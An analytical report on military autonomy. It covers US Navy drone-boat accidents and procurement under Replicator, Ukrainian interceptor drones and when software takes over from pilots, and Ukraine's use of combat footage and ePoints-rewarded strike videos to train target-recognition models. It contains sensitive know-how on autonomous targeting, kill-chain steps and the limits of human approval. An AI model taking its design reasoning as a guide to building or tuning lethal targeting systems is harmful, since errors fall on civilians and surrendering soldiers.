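The Navy's test team held a safety stand-down, a pause to review procedures, immediately after the June accident. The July collision happened weeks later, but it was a different kind of failure. Manson reports three changes after the June accident: a physical button on the boats, a prominent display of their operating mode, and an agreement among rival companies to share safety lessons.

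| Problem on 23 June | Reported fix | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A remote command released the safety lock | A physical button that blocks accidental commands | Someone has to set it correctly before each tow |
| People nearby could not see the boat's mode | A prominent mode display | It helps only if someone is looking, and only if the boat's own record of its mode is right |
| The towboat captain could not take control | None reported | A button on the drone's hull is out of reach from a towboat or the water |
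| The 80-metre rule applied to a boat on a tow line | None reported | The rule could cause the same behaviour if autonomy came on during another tow |

The button is the strongest of these measures because it does not depend on the software that failed. But it is better suited to a harbour than to combat, because an enemy who got alongside might use it to disable the boat. If the Navy removes such buttons before combat, crews who recover or tow the boats in a war zone will lose a protection that the test crews had.

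Sharing lessons matters because the firms compete for the same contracts and have a commercial reason not to disclose their failures. Navy spokespeople also would not confirm that the drone in the accident was a GARC, or say whether the mistaken command came from a person or a technical malfunction. Outsiders who ran similar boats would have needed both facts to check their own.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to Reuters. The pause does not establish that L3Harris caused either accident. The company said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its software.

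### The Replicator deadline

The June accident came less than two months before Replicator's August 2025 delivery deadline. That schedule led the Pentagon to buy boats while their autonomy was still being tested, though nothing published shows that haste caused the operator's slip. By August the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month and had delivered more than 100. Any fault found in testing was therefore likely to be present in boats the Navy already owned. Adding a button to each boat is fairly cheap, but correcting how two companies' software works together takes longer.

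People familiar with the programme told the Journal that Navy officers had pushed for the GARC without clearly understanding its limits, and that the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested boats and software before buying them. Three of the dozen or so autonomous systems in Replicator were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them.

The problems continued at a showcase in California in August. The rudder failed on one BlackSea boat, which drifted away, and the software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Some participants still called the event a success and regarded mishaps as a normal part of taking risks. The Air Force defends its drone crashes similarly, but the June accident endangered a towboat captain who had no control over the drone boat.

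Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones instead of the thousands it was meant to, though a former director of the effort said thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025). Manson adds that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat.

### The programme since the accidents

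The Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new group under Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had less than two years to deliver the drones. The Navy also took responsibilities away from the office that bought its drone boats, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools its Unmanned Programs for Speed* (2025) describes. That office had lost its admiral in May 2025, before either accident.

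In June 2026 Congress's audit office released a public version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's robotic systems, which found that the Navy must improve how it develops them (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again* reports that in August the Navy replaced the head of its robotics portfolio after eight months and put a single manager in charge. The Navy said this would correct years of practices that had "dispersed accountability". The change could make one person answerable for how a boat, its software and its operators work together, but its stated aims also include faster delivery.

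In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that GARCs had patrolled for more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles during operations against Iran, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These figures imply an average of about 5 knots, less than a quarter of the GARC's specified speed, so they are weak evidence about the kind of high-speed driving that preceded the July collision. The Pentagon did not say how often operators had to intervene or how much of the time the boats drove themselves. Another GARC had recently become inoperable during a failed test in the region.

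In July 2026 three Corsairs struck a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat. That month a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, which sank a retired warship off Hawaii. Barrett notes that operators can drive the GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, but does not say which they did in the exercise. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the unit that ran it, had told The Wall Street Journal in June that her unit had turned a boat designed for a limited set of tasks into one that can also do escort and surveillance. She added that "we don't even know where we're going to take it yet". Escort work would put the drones close to crewed ships again, where a drone that is in the wrong mode or misses an obstacle could endanger the people aboard.

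## Ukraine's interceptor drones: remote pilots and machine guidance

Ukraine defends its cities against Russian attack drones partly with interceptors, small drones that fly into an attacker or explode beside it. Human pilots still fly most of them, some from hundreds of kilometres away. Software has begun to take over the last part of the flight, and in a few models almost all of it. These drones are going through early deployment in combat, unlike the American boats and aircraft.

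Most of the drones attacking Ukraine are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. The common version is propeller-driven and cruises at about 185 km/h. Ukraine first fought them with searchlights and truck-mounted machine guns, which occupied some 50,000 people, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* (2025), a RUSI commentary by the land warfare researcher Jack Watling. Russia then began flying the drones at up to 13,000 feet, beyond the guns' range, so Ukraine needed a cheap weapon that could reach them at that height. All of Ukraine's defences together now shoot down 90 to 95 percent of ordinary Shaheds, according to *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026).

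### One interception, from radar to impact

A New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, reposted by Low (2026) in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, follows a test of the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, against a replica Shahed. Combined with the detection network around Kyiv that Moroziuk describes in *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026), it gives a fair picture of a combat interception:

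1. **Detection (machines and people).** Radars and other sensors track the incoming drone, and a command post passes its direction, altitude and distance to a crew.
2. **Launch (person).** The crew arms the interceptor, and the pilot takes off and flies towards the target.
3. **Search (software).** The interceptor's software finds the target in the camera picture, long before the pilot could, and marks it with a green square.
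4. **Identification (person).** The pilot flies closer until the target's shape is clear on the screen.
5. **Pursuit (software).** The pilot orders the software to follow the target and lets go of the controls.
6. **Strike (person, then software).** When the interceptor is close enough, the pilot presses a button and the software completes the attack.

Until the last button press, the pilot can abort the attack by doing nothing. Varenikova doesn't say whether the pilot can call it off after that.

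Other interceptors divide the work differently.

| | Pilot flies throughout | Person picks the target, software finishes | No approval for each interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sting | P1-SUN Long, MaXon's interceptor | Octopus, by one account |
| Who steers at the end | The pilot | Software | Software |
| Who decides to strike | The pilot | The pilot or operator | Software, under rules set beforehand |
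| How a person can stop it | Steer away | Withhold the final order, or cancel | Override it, if the link works |

### Pilots in another city

On 23 April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that interceptors had shot down targets while their pilots were "hundreds and thousands of kilometres" away. More than ten manufacturers had already added remote control to their systems, and pilots could work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad (Levytska, 2026, *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away*).

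The pilot can be far from the ground station, but the interceptor stays fairly close to it. The Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, has a radius of about 20 km, which a stronger video transmitter could extend to 30 km by the maker's estimate, according to Vivdych's *A 4-watt video link passed Ukraine’s state tests, its maker says* (2026). SkyFall's remote control works from anywhere with a stable internet connection, according to Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long*. People still have to arm and launch the interceptor on site, so remote control protects the pilot but not the whole crew.

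The evidence for shootdowns from "hundreds" of kilometres away is better than for "thousands". On 17 April, Wild Hornets announced that a pilot had flown its Sting interceptor from 2,000 km away. *Dyki Shershni video shows Sting interceptor drone being controlled from 2,000 km away* (Levytska, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pilot was in another country and the interceptor in northern Ukraine, but *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (Pakhnyuk, 2026) places the pilot in northern Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent noted that the company had not identified the target or the date. By July, Wild Hornets was crediting its pilots with shootdowns from more than 500 km away and describing the 2,000 km flight only as a demonstration of control, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian Armed Forces pilots down first 1,000 Russian drones*. Fedorov's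 "thousands" may refer to another manufacturer's result.

The number of shootdowns matters more than the record distance. By July, Wild Hornets had counted more than 1,000 shootdowns by remote Sting pilots, including over 600 around Kyiv and over 350 in the Odesa region. It says Stings overall shot down more than 9,000 Shahed-type drones in the first half of the year. Remote pilots therefore probably accounted for about one in ten Sting shootdowns, though the two counts cover slightly different periods and targets.

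Remote control eases the shortage of pilots without giving software any more authority. A trained pilot can switch from a quiet sector to a station in a busy one within the same night. But each pilot still flies only one interceptor at a time, so a mass attack can occupy every available pilot.

### When control passes to the software

Flying by hand is hardest in the last few hundred metres. In LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier named Luka says that a pilot has to spot the target from about 200 metres, while the programs that predict its path can be off by a kilometre. He was training on Merops, an American interceptor from a project involving former Google head Eric Schmidt. Merops finds and locks onto the target from further away, and one of Luka's crewmates estimated that this made the job 50 percent easier.

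Transferring control to the software earlier gives it more time to correct for a bad radar track, but the person authorises the transfer with less information. SkyFall's pilot waited for a recognisable shape, whereas the operator of an interceptor from MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up, decides much sooner. DroneXL (2026), citing an interview with MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, describes two button presses. The first launches the interceptor, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator then selects a target on a display fed by radar and presses Start. The interceptor's camera has probably not detected the target by then, so the operator approves a radar track and the software identifies the target visually later.

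Another Ukrainian design, LITAVR, requires human approval near the end of the interception. Its maker calls it fully autonomous, but it slows down a few hundred metres from the target and follows it until a person presses "Intercept", according to RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026). This gives the operator a much better view, but the interceptor must be fast enough to keep pace with the target, and the link must work at the moment of decision. LITAVR had not yet been through combat trials when its maker presented it in July.

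After the early approval, MaXon's operator can still cancel the attack at any moment, according to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. The time available to do so depends on how fast the interceptor and its target approach each other. Suppose the camera first shows the target clearly at one kilometre. An interceptor flying at 250 km/h behind an ordinary Shahed gains on it at 65 km/h and needs about 55 seconds to reach it. If they meet head-on, the closing speed is 435 km/h and the operator has about eight seconds.

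Russia's newer jet-powered drones shorten that window further. An engineer quoted in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Rushton, 2026) said the Geran-5 is 150 km/h faster than the Geran-4, too fast to chase, so interceptors will have to meet it from the front. If the Geran-5 flies at 650 km/h and the interceptor at 310 km/h, they close the last kilometre between them in under four seconds. The operators in the Sirius robot study took about two seconds to react to a mistake, and the link to a pilot in another city adds more delay. The operator would still have a veto on screen, but few people could use it in time.

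A person also sometimes has to take back control. DroneXL reports that pilots made "minor manual corrections" during MaXon's trial near Kharkiv, but doesn't say how many. Weather may cause more serious takeovers. Oleksandr, who runs an interceptor training project at the Ukrainian charity Dignitas, told LB.ua that no camera had yet coped with bad weather. One of his instructors disagreed because he had intercepted drones in hail, heavy snow and fog, but he had been flying by hand, without an automatic lock.

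Solntsev, by contrast, cites bad weather as a reason to remove the pilot. Both views can be right about different parts of the flight. An autopilot supplied with radar data can fly through cloud to the right area, but the camera that guides the final approach still needs a clear view of the target. If software takes over the easy interceptions on clear nights, pilots will get less practice and be needed only for the hardest ones.

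### Systems said to need no approval

*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes the British-Ukrainian Octopus interceptor as designed to detect and destroy incoming drones without a human approving each interception. Watling's commentary for RUSI describes Octopus as guiding itself by image recognition in the final phase. Watling doesn't discuss who approves the attack, so the two accounts are compatible. But a human could have approved the target before the interceptor began guiding itself, and a single opinion piece is weak evidence that no human approval is needed.

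SkyFall is testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects an attack, according to Varenikova's report. In June, *Ukrainian-made P1-SUN interceptors have downed over 3,500 Shahed drones* (Konyk, 2026) described the company's full automation as a proof of concept. An automatic launch would not by itself remove human control, since an interceptor could take off, climb and wait for an order. It would save the minutes a human takes to react to the alarm, but some flights would be wasted.

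### Several figures of 95 percent

The best-known figure for Ukraine's interceptors comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*, which describes MaXon's technology as automating "95% of the full interception cycle". The ministry doesn't explain how it calculated this. If it counted steps, the remaining 5 percent would include choosing the target and ordering the attack, the steps that matter most for human control. Similar figures in other accounts measure different things.

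| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, June 2026 | The part of an interception that MaXon's system automates |
| 90–95% | DroneXL, on MaXon's trial | How autonomous the trial interceptions were, with pilots making minor corrections |
| 95% | DroneXL, on Merops | Hits, once the pilot has brought the interceptor within sight of the target |
| At least 95% | Fedorov, April 2026 | A goal for the share of all enemy aircraft, drones and missiles neutralised |
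| 90–95% | Moskalenko | Ordinary Shaheds shot down by all of Ukraine's defences together |

Only the Merops figure is a hit rate for machine guidance, and it excludes flights in which the pilot never got close enough to see the target. LB.ua's account offers a partial check. One Merops crew destroyed 32 targets with 34 drones in a single shift, or 94 percent. The most targets any interceptor crew destroyed in a shift was 47, with 54 drones, or 87 percent. Both are record shifts, so they show what crews can achieve at their best.

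A fair comparison of guided and unguided interceptors would need the same crews to fly both against similar targets in similar weather, and would count every launch. None of the manufacturers' figures comes from such a trial. SkyFall credits its interceptors with "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025 among thousands of interceptions, but gives no number of attempts. It claimed to have downed more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months. If "dozens" means fewer than 100, AI-assisted strikes were less than 3 percent of that total. Watling writes that Octopus's guidance significantly improves its chance of a hit, but gives no figure.

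CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That figure covers drone strikes in general rather than interceptions alone, and part of the gain presumably comes from strikes on ground targets, where pilots often lose the video feed in the last seconds.

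The makers, the ministry and the units that use the interceptors supply nearly all the figures. Each has a reason to report success, and independent checks are scarce. Even an honest count involves judgement. LB.ua's interviewees recalled a jet-powered Shahed that lost control under jamming and circled near their position. A volunteer tried five times to hit it before it crashed on its own, and someone counting generously might have credited her with bringing it down.

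Lange (2026), who tests such systems professionally, writes that most interceptor demonstrations produce few or no takedowns because the sensors and guidance software are hard to train and easily go wrong. He was promoting his own series of articles on the subject, but Oleksandr's experience supports him. Manufacturers have asked Oleksandr's project to test interceptors that could not fly properly. Neither complaint applies to the Sting or the P1-SUN, which have long combat records, but both are reasons to distrust advertising that calls an interceptor "autonomous".

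Any hit rate also goes out of date quickly. In summer 2025 Russia gave its Shaheds an evasion technology, and Merops's engineers needed two weeks to counter it. They were that fast because they were in constant touch with the crews. When crews don't report faults, the next correction is delayed for everyone else. An instructor told LB.ua that some crews keep faults to themselves, and that one had stopped updating its ground station's software and couldn't explain why.

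The spread of jet-powered drones was a larger change. Rushton reports that President Zelensky acknowledged on 28 September 2026 that Ukraine was shooting down only 57 percent of them. MaXon's interceptor has a top speed of 300 km/h, so it can't catch a drone flying at 400 to 500 km/h. Its results against ordinary Shaheds are weak evidence of whether its guidance would work in a head-on interception, where the closing speed would be more than twice as high.

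### Why handover is advancing here first

Pilots are the scarcest part of the system. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, but training people to fly them takes much longer, and Ukraine's existing pilots are on duty around the clock. In June, Wild Hornets and a Ukrainian foundation planned to train 300 more Sting operators, according to dev.ua. Software that needs only a few button presses would let less skilled people do the job.

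Russia also attacks with enough drones to exhaust any crew. After one attack in April 2026, Ukraine reported that it had shot down or neutralised 636 drones and that 20 had hit targets, according to Popeski's *Ukraine has remote-control drones that can hit targets at great distance* (2026). Katola's *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026) reports that faster drones can cut a gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Russia has also begun fitting jammers to its Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). A jammer aboard the target is most effective at close range, when a remote pilot needs the video most, but an interceptor that has already locked on can complete the attack without the pilot's video.

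Above all, a mistake usually does little harm. A Shahed has no crew, and if the software loses it or chases a cloud, Ukraine wastes an interceptor, which costs about $1,000 for a P1-SUN and about $15,000 for a Merops. A Shahed that gets through may kill people in their homes. The Cipher Brief therefore argues that requiring human approval for every interception during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

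That argument is stronger for machine guidance than for dropping human approval. Flying an interceptor to its target takes a pilot minutes, but approving the target takes seconds, so automating only the flight would remove most of the delay. If 100 drones crossed one operator's sector in an hour, the operator would have 36 seconds for each, enough to check a radar track against a map of friendly flights. If they crossed in ten minutes, the operator would have six seconds for each and would approve targets reflexively, without properly checking them.

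MaXon's plans would bring that point closer. Solntsev wants one operator to run several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometres away, as a Patriot command post directs several launchers. Each added site would leave the operator less time per target. DroneXL raised the same problem when discussing SkyFall's tests, writing that nobody has said on the record what happens to the human steps when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can authorise attacks.

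### Friendly aircraft, wreckage and tired pilots

Ukrainian fighter jets hunt Shaheds in the same airspace as the interceptors. According to Moroziuk, gun crews near Kyiv may fire only within designated sectors, which protect civilians and friendly aircraft. A similar boundary in an interceptor's software would help because it would apply even when the operator was too busy to notice a friendly jet. Such limits are more important for MaXon's interceptor because it can break off and chase a second target, which may be outside the area the operator checked.

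Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners when the full-scale invasion began in 2022, so almost everything flying there is military. This removes the risk of the worst mistake, shooting down an airliner. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have agreements with Ukraine on countering drones, have busy civilian airspace. The absence of such mistakes in Ukraine would not show that a system is safe to use in those countries.

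A successful interception also drops wreckage, sometimes with the Shahed's warhead still intact. Ukrainian forces try to hit drones over the countryside before they reach Kyiv, and Moroziuk spoke to the deputy director of a farm where workers had found three, four or even five in the fields. The interceptor also carries explosive, about one kilogram in MaXon's case. A pilot who sees a village below can delay the strike for ten seconds, but software that strikes as soon as it can will not delay unless someone has given it the locations of villages. A design like LITAVR's, which follows the target and waits, would let the operator choose where to strike.

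Remote control greatly reduces the danger to pilots. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week when Russia's elite drone unit targeted them. Working remotely does not lighten the workload, however, because a pilot who can connect to any station can work through every raid in the country instead of resting when no drones approach a particular position. On one day in late September, air raid alerts in Kyiv totaled more than 20 hours. Many crews are also volunteers who take shifts outside their civilian jobs. One volunteer interviewed by LB.ua works as a physical therapist.

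Fatigue also affects supervision, and its effects are harder to notice than in manual flying, where a tired pilot visibly misses the target. A tired operator who approves targets for software may approve all of them, and the results will look normal until one of the targets is a friendly aircraft.

### Strikes on people and vehicles

The same companies are already using this technology against ground targets. In SkyFall's forest test, a pilot marked points near a moving minivan and the software shifted its aim onto the vehicle. The system also locked onto a colleague posing as a Russian soldier, then waited for the pilot's order to strike or stand down. Six of seven companies passed official tests of drones that detect and hit moving ground targets, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), a machine-written summary. RSIS's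 *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) counts 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The campaign relies on semi-autonomous drones that home in on their targets despite jamming.

There is a clear military reason to use autonomous drones against ground targets, since a drone that keeps working without a link is at least as useful against a truck as against a Shahed. But success against Shaheds is poor evidence that software can safely choose targets on the ground, because the software has rarely had to reject objects that look like targets but aren't.

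Even with the same accuracy, a larger share of the software's attacks will be mistaken where genuine targets are rarer. Suppose it attacks 95 percent of genuine targets and mistakenly attacks 1 percent of everything else. On a night when 980 Shaheds and 20 other aircraft cross the sky, it would make 931 correct attacks and an average of 0.2 mistaken ones. On a road with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it would make 19 correct attacks and about 10 mistaken ones, so about one attack in three would hit civilians.

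Real ground targets are also harder to recognise. Shaheds share a few known shapes and fly in from Russian territory, whereas on the ground both armies use similar vehicles, and civilians drive vans like the one in SkyFall's test. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate the decision to a machine. Unlike a Shahed, even a correctly identified enemy soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender.

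Operators also usually have more time to decide on a strike against a ground target than on an interception. If a truck escapes while an operator hesitates, a drone may find it again the next day, but a Shahed over the suburbs will hit something within minutes. The Cipher Brief, which supports supervised autonomy for air defence, therefore argues that people should keep real control over slower and more consequential decisions.

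### Whether a capable model fits on the drone

A small, specialised model is enough to recognise a Shahed, but deciding whether a van is carrying ammunition or a family takes something closer to general understanding. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that general-purpose AI systems still can't match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield demands. Large models can reason about context, but they haven't proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many tasks. In a head-on interception at a closing speed of 435 km/h, the two drones would get 120 metres closer in the time a model took one second to answer.

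Size is a separate obstacle. A more capable model needs a heavier, more expensive chip that uses more power, and a small drone can't carry it. Running the model on a computer elsewhere avoids the weight, but the drone then depends again on a link that the enemy can jam. GovAI estimates that, if current trends hold, models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. The estimate doesn't cover whether those models would work fast enough and well enough in combat.

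GovAI expects militaries to field less robust systems in the meantime, especially where no civilians or friendly forces are present. Interceptors flying over empty countryside nearly fit that description. For other missions, GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future and to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions.

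## Ukraine's combat footage as training data

Ukraine trains target-recognition software for its drones on video from earlier combat flights. Crews upload strike videos to prove that they hit something, and the defence ministry reuses such footage for this training. The strike videos usually show where a pilot succeeded, unlike the takeovers in the American programmes, which show where a machine went wrong.

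### From a flight to a trained model

The video passes through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, which combines a shared digital map with live drone footage. James Andreasen, a US Army pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes its use in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. His account and Ukrainian officials' descriptions imply this sequence:

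1. **Recording.** The drone sends live video to its pilot, and the crew can also stream it into DELTA for other units to watch.
2. **Detection.** Avengers, the ministry's recognition software, scans the stream and flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the image, classifies the object as far as the evidence allows (perhaps only as "car" or "unknown") and adds it to the map.
3. **Strike.** A crew attacks the target and uploads its video.
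4. **Confirmation.** Each claimed hit needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). One may come from the attacking drone and another from a surveillance drone that films the result.
5. **Labelling.** Annotators mark and name the objects in selected frames.
6. **Training.** A developer submits code to a secure platform, which trains a model on the labelled frames.
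7. **Return to the front.** The model goes into DELTA or onto a drone, and new flights produce more video.

In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, an AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says labelling and training are the most expensive and time-consuming parts of building a good model. He considers the quality of the labels far more important than that of the model. Other developers complained that footage varies widely in quality and that units often keep it in separate databases.

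The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January, and more than 75,000 video streams a day. Avengers processes more than 100,000 streams a month, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. If both figures count streams in the same way, Avengers processes only about 4 percent of them, and whoever chooses those streams influences what it can learn.

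### How ePoints shape the record

DELTA also tallies points for the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, better known as ePoints. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of the government agency that devised the scheme, told The Washington Post, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The current version dates from August 2025, according to *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market* on the government site Digital State UA. The first unit to use it received its drones six days after ordering them.

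Officials change the values as the war changes. Killing a Russian soldier earned six points in an earlier version described in Euromaidan Press' *Politico* and 12 from September 2025. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025) reports awards of 25 points for killing a drone operator and 120 for using a drone to capture a soldier. Published values for destroying a tank were 40 points in the earlier version and eight in mid-2025, according to DroneXL (2025). The current values are classified.

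In September 2025, the month the reward for hitting soldiers doubled, drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russians, twice as many as in October 2024. The points cannot explain the whole increase, because the number of competing units also grew from 95 in August to 400 that autumn.

Two commanders interviewed by The Guardian denied that points decide whom their crews attack. Yuriy Fedorenko said his regiment sometimes has orders to destroy low-scoring targets, and Andriy Poltoratskyi said the competition stops whenever the Russians launch an offensive. Both have an interest in defending the scheme, but they may well be right. The training data can be skewed even if every crew chooses its targets properly, because crews have a strong reason to save and upload successful attacks and much less reason to upload a miss or a flight over a van that turned out to be carrying a family.

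Drone makers also have reason to care about the score. In sUAS News' *New General Cherry's numbers by Delta are hard* (2026), one manufacturer advertises that its drones destroyed more than 20,000 targets in June, about a tenth of the ministry's total for that month. The company also says it upgrades its drones in response to every report from the front. If most of those reports describe hits, its engineers will learn less about why its drones miss.

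Mission Control, added to DELTA in early 2026, replaced two paper forms on which units had reported their drone missions. It records mission performance as well as results, so it could balance the record by preserving misses and cancelled attacks. The ministry has not said whether footage from those missions also reaches the people who train models.

### The archives that reports confuse

Several organisations hold large collections of Ukrainian combat video, and news reports often confuse them. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a government ministry's portal, opened in March 2026, as giving allies direct access to more than two million hours of footage. The portal does not give direct access to its data, and the figure matches that of OCHI, a separate non-profit system.

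*Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024) reports that OCHI's developers built it in 2022 so that commanders could see video from all nearby drones on one screen, and only later started storing the footage. By December 2024, OCHI was collecting video from more than 15,000 crews.

Avengers, the recognition software inside DELTA, is also easily confused with Avengers Labs, the platform on which companies train their own models using the ministry's labelled frames. The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform that focuses on aerial targets such as Shaheds. The ministry and its partners built it with the US company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

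The Virginia company Enabled Intelligence sells its footage library, EView. In DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), chief executive Peter Kant says the footage is already labelled and could also help companies develop delivery drones. He does not disclose where it came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether it overlaps with the other archives or whether the crews who filmed it agreed to the sale.

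| Archive | Size and contents | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCHI | Two million hours of frontline drone video, growing by five or six terabytes a day | Size as of December 2024 | Founder was talking to foreign allies; no published terms |
| Ministry's labelled frames | Five million frames of vehicles, weapons, infantry and aircraft | Ministry announced access for allies in March 2026 | Through Avengers Labs |
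| Avengers Labs | The platform for training models on those frames | Opened to Ukrainian firms and promised to Britain in August 2026 | Approved firms, under licence, with no downloads |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Visual and thermal data on aerial targets; size not given | Launched in January 2026 | More than 100 Ukrainian companies by mid-June 2026 |
| Enabled Intelligence's EView | More than 500,000 hours of labelled drone video | Announced in June 2026 | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |

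Played consecutively at 25 frames a second, the ministry's five million frames would last only about 56 hours, a tiny fraction of the running time of OCHI's set. But they come from tens of thousands of flights, and people have marked the objects in them.

### What a confirmed strike teaches

Combat video shows things that are difficult to stage. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, gives examples in *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. They include how a tank looks from different angles, how explosions look on a thermal camera and how vehicles try to hide. The footage also shows how people react to an approaching drone, such as a soldier jumping aside or a driver swerving.

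Most of this data trains software to recognise objects rather than to fly. Public descriptions of the archives list images, video and sensor readings, but not the pilot's control movements, which the US Army's landing experiment relied on. Without those movements, a developer can train software to find a truck but has no direct record of how the pilot steered towards it.

Confirming that a drone struck something doesn't establish that the attack was lawful. The Washington Post describes two videos from April 2026 that a National Guard brigade submitted for points. In the first, a Russian soldier notices the drone when it is almost upon him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The second shows his body. The newspaper interprets the gesture as panic, and a soldier who runs has not clearly surrendered. But the laws of war forbid attacking someone who has, and the videos would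 have confirmed the strike equally well if he had clearly surrendered.

If an annotator labels a surrendering soldier only as "infantry", a model may learn that a person with raised hands is a target. The ministry's public list of categories, which may be incomplete, consists of tanks, artillery, air defence, infantry and aerial targets. It has no category for civilians, medics, the wounded or people who are surrendering. ePoints reward captures highly, so crews have a good reason to film surrenders, and the ministry could use that footage to add a surrender category.

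Suppose crews inspect 1,000 suspicious vehicles, reject 200 as civilian, attack the other 800 and hit 400. A training set made only from confirmed hits would contain 400 targets and no civilian vehicles, so a model that called every vehicle a target would score 100 percent on it. Adding the 200 cancelled attacks would expose this fault, and they are also the cases in which human judgement prevented a mistake.

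The real archives are less extreme, because DELTA also carries reconnaissance video, and the people who check Avengers' alerts can classify an object as friendly or unknown. The ministry doesn't publish how many such examples reach the training set.

Human mistakes can also enter the data. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's pickup for a military one and hits it, two clear videos may confirm the strike, and a model trained on that label will learn the mistake. Takeovers present the same problem, since many of the human corrections were poor. A wrong strike label is harder to discover than a poor correction because the vehicle has been destroyed and nobody may be able to reach the wreck.

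Software can also pass its detection failures on to later versions. When Avengers misses a type of vehicle, nobody receives an alert. Unless a person happens to notice the vehicle, it gets no label, and the next version has no example to learn from.

Even correctly labelled footage goes out of date. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so software trained on older images may not recognise a tank, according to an article for CEPA, a US think tank. Constant updates help, but the ministry delays releasing data to outside companies to protect troops who are still fighting. Longer delays protect the troops better but leave the companies with older data.

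### Whether the data make weapons more precise

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that real-world data significantly improve the accuracy of target recognition, but gives no before-and-after figures. Its most specific claim is that Avengers detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. According to Modern War Institute, the 70 percent covers only vehicles and equipment visible in video that the software has processed. Infantry are smaller and easier to hide, so the figure may not hold for them.

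Under either description, the 70 percent is what engineers call recall, the share of real targets that the software finds. A claim about mistaken attacks needs a different measure, confusingly also named precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

*TP* is the number of real targets that the software flags, *FN* is the number it misses, and *FP* is the number of other objects it flags by mistake. Suppose the software finds 70 of 100 military vehicles on a road. If it also flags nine civilian cars, 89 percent of its alerts are correct. If it instead flags 180 civilian cars, only 28 percent of its alerts are correct. Recall is 70 percent in both cases. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate or describe the test.

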